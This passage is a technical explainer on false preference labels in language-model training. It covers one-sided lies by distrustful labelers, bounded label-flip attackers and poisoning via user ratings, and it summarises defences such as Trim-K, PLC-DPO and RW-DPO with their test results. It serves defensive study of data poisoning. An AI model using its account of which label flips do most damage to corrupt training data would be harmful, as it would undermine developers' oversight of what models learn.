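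One-sided lies break a more basic assumption, that both labels are equally likely to be false. The correction is the same as Warner's formula for the spinner, which turns a recorded share $q$ into $(q-f)/(1-2f)$. For the random flips in the example, this gives (0.56 − 0.2)/0.6, the true 60%. For the one-sided lies, it gives (0.40 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 33%. The correction increases the underestimate from 20 points to 27 because it enlarges B's false majority.

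A formula that allows for the direction of the lies would work. If a share $a$ of A's supporters report B, and a share $b$ of B's supporters report A, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q-b}{1-a-b}.$$

With $a=1/3$ and $b=0$, this is 0.40/0.667, or 60%. But the developer can't determine $a$ and $b$ from the labels alone. A recorded 40% could equally come from 100 honest people, 40 of whom prefer A. A test that varies what people are told about how their labels will be used could provide an estimate for the topics it covers, if people answer honestly when they expect no training. The developer would also need a separate estimate for each topic, because the answer people are afraid to give may be the first in one comparison and the second in the next.

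### Assuming a limit on the false labels

Another approach assumes only a limit on how many labels are false, not which ones or why. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) consider an adversary who can inspect the whole dataset and then change any labels, up to a fraction α of the total. This covers every pattern of false labels, including one-sided lies. User ratings need similar caution because people can abuse them to alter a model, as Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis*.

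Zhou and colleagues prove, again for simplified models, that when labels are flipped purely at random, the error in the trained model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons cannot remove all the error when people lie deliberately. If they can flip up to 20% of the labels, a true split of 60 to 40 can become 40 to 60 whether the developer has a hundred labels or a million. A developer who records 40% can conclude only that the true share is between 20% and 60%.

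They also find that false labels do more harm if they enter after a privacy program adds noise than if they enter before. This fits the earlier example of labelers who bypass the program.

No method can work once about half of the reports are false. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) proves this for people who rank several goals, such as price and quality. The smallest achievable error grows as the false share approaches half, and beyond half the data fit a reordered set of preferences as well as the true one. A much smaller share is enough to reverse a close vote, as when 11 labelers reversed a 60–40 majority in an earlier example.

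In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) base a training method on an assumed limit. Each comparison pushes the model in a direction that depends on how the two answers differ. In the simplified models they study, reversing a comparison's label changes that push by a fixed amount, and comparisons whose answers differ more have a larger amount. The developer can therefore rank comparisons by how much damage a false label could do, without knowing which labels are false.

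If the developer thinks that at most $K$ labels are false, it can delete the $K$ comparisons at the top of the ranking. Yang and colleagues call this Trim-K. Their other version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps these comparisons but gives them low weights, which rise gradually to 1 at the cut-off. With Trim-K, the false labels that remain can shift the average push by at most

$$\frac{K\delta}{N-K},$$

where $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $\delta$ is the largest possible damage from any comparison that the developer kept. The guarantee adds a second term for the bias that comes from deleting honest data. If $K$ is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the developer throws away good labels for nothing.

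They tested both versions, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K, on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, after reversing 30% of the labels. When they reversed the most damaging labels, ordinary DPO produced a model at a distance of 0.155 from one trained on clean data. Trim-K cut this distance to 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K to 0.064. The gains were small against a subtler attack designed to steer the model towards a chosen target. Both versions also needed an extra penalty for moving far from the starting model, and they reduced the distance by 9% and 5% compared with DPO under the same penalty. In tests with fewer reversed labels, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack.

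Trim-K is suited to defending against an attacker who picks the most damaging comparisons to falsify. Frightened labelers instead lie in comparisons that involve whatever they fear. If those comparisons fall in the middle of the ranking, the method keeps the false labels and deletes honest ones about something else.

### Predicting which labels are false

Mistakes are more likely on some comparisons than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the probability that each comparison's label is flipped, using the length of the two answers, how unlikely the text is under the model, and the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. Training alternates between improving these estimates and improving the model. If the estimated probability exceeds 50%, the method trains on the opposite label.

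One method for training on false preference labels was tested on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-generated preferences, with 40% of the labels reversed. A small model trained with this method ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) and 47.7% for a correction method from 2024. The test favoured the method because the reversed labels were chosen using the kind of rule it is designed to detect. The proof that the method recovers the right preferences also assumes that the estimated rates of label reversal are accurate.

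The method can't represent one-sided lies either. The properties it uses stay the same if the two answers swap places, so it gives a false vote for A the same probability as a false vote for B. It could fit a fall from 60% to 40% only by treating every label on the comparison as reversed.

*One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to handling feedback from people who distrust the system, because it allows for biases that point in one direction. It treats the recorded preferences as a mixture of what people really want and one or more biases, such as a liking for long answers. For each bias, the developer needs an extra set of comparisons in which that bias is especially strong. A model first learns the bias from these comparisons, then trains on the main data with a penalty for resembling it.

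When they made 15% of the labels favour harmful answers, their model had a harmfulness score of 2.94, compared with 3.67 for ordinary DPO and 3.96 for the 2024 correction. In another test, where 30% of labels favoured long answers, their model won 49% of comparisons with the starting model, while the 2024 correction won 57%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons and may itself have favoured the longer answers that the corrected model gave.

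To use this on answers distorted by distrust, a developer would need examples of them. The group in the three-group test that expected training could provide some. Nobody seems to have tried it.

### Letting the model question its labels

Two other methods from 2026 need no information about the biases. They compare each label with the preferences the model has learned so far.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, August 2026) starts with ordinary training, then measures how strongly the model favours the recorded winner of each comparison, relative to other comparisons. It uses this to calculate how much weight to give to keeping the label, reversing it or treating the pair as a tie. Across 57 combinations of models, datasets and benchmarks, it won 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on average, while the next-best method won 55.5%.

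*RW-DPO* (Luo and colleagues, October 2026) gives every label a weight, where 1 means trusting the label, ½ means ignoring it and 0 means reversing it. Each label starts at 1 and stays there unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts it.

Luo and colleagues compared several methods after randomly reversing labels in about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred each trained model's answers to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. A score of 50% means the judge favored neither model.

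| Method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| 2024 correction, using the true flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The newer methods did better with false labels than ordinary DPO did without them, which is impressive, but this doesn't show that they are good at finding false labels. Both also beat ordinary DPO when nobody had reversed any labels, by 53.8% for PLC-DPO and 52.8% for RW-DPO, so part of the benefit may come from trusting every label a little less. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than they would by chance. RW-DPO was more selective, but it flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. At those rates, in a dataset with 3% false labels, about 93% of the labels it flagged would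 actually be correct.

Both methods also depend on the model having learned mostly the right preferences. If one-sided lies turn a 60–40 majority for A into a 40–60 minority, the model learns to prefer B. The methods will then weaken or reverse the honest votes for A because those votes contradict the model.

Luo and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, RW-DPO finds the clearer false labels provided that the model starts out pointing in the right direction. They note that false labels linked to the content can prevent that. In simulations with randomly flipped labels, RW-DPO's error was 40% lower than ordinary DPO's. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature and so pushed the model in one direction, it was only 21% lower. None of these experiments used labels from people who had a reason to lie.

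### What to check, and what to do with doubtful labels

Because carelessness is easier to detect than strategic misreporting, and random answers blur every other test, a developer should look for it before anything else. A sensible order is:

1. Decide whether each task has a right answer. If it asks for an opinion, don't use disagreement with the majority as evidence against anyone.
2. Use obvious comparisons and repeated ones to find people who click at random.
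3. Estimate how far distrust shifts the answers on sensitive subjects, by varying the stated use or with a list experiment.
4. Work out which results a shift of that size could have reversed.
5. Train one model with ordinary DPO and another with a robust method, and have people examine the subjects on which the two behave differently.

If both models give the same answers, that is weak reassurance about random errors. It says little about shared lies, which would mislead both.

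Discarding labels makes sense when they contain no information, such as those from someone who fails the obvious comparisons half the time, but it is a poor response to unusual opinions. In the example of 10,000 labelers, discarding the work of everyone who failed the test would remove nearly two people who hadn't misreported for every one who had, and it would disproportionately remove people with rare tastes.

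**Down-weighting** labels loses less information than discarding them when the developer is unsure whether they are false, and it suits labels that are probably just noisy. It can't correct false labels that all favor the same response. If such labels have produced a recorded split of 40 for A and 60 for B, halving the weight of all 100 still leaves B ahead. It only makes that comparison count for less in training, which might be useful as a temporary measure.

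**Re-asking** is the most expensive method, so a developer should save it for important results that distrust could have reversed. Asking the same people again under the same conditions would probably produce the same lies. The developer should instead have an organisation that labelers trust ask new people, with a believable promise about how their answers will be used. A hundred new answers are often enough. If 60% of people prefer A, there is only about a 2% chance that fewer than half of a random hundred will say so. If the new answers agree with the old ones, the developer can keep the original labels. If they don't, it should train on the new answers and treat its other labels on the same subject as suspect until it has re-asked some of those questions.
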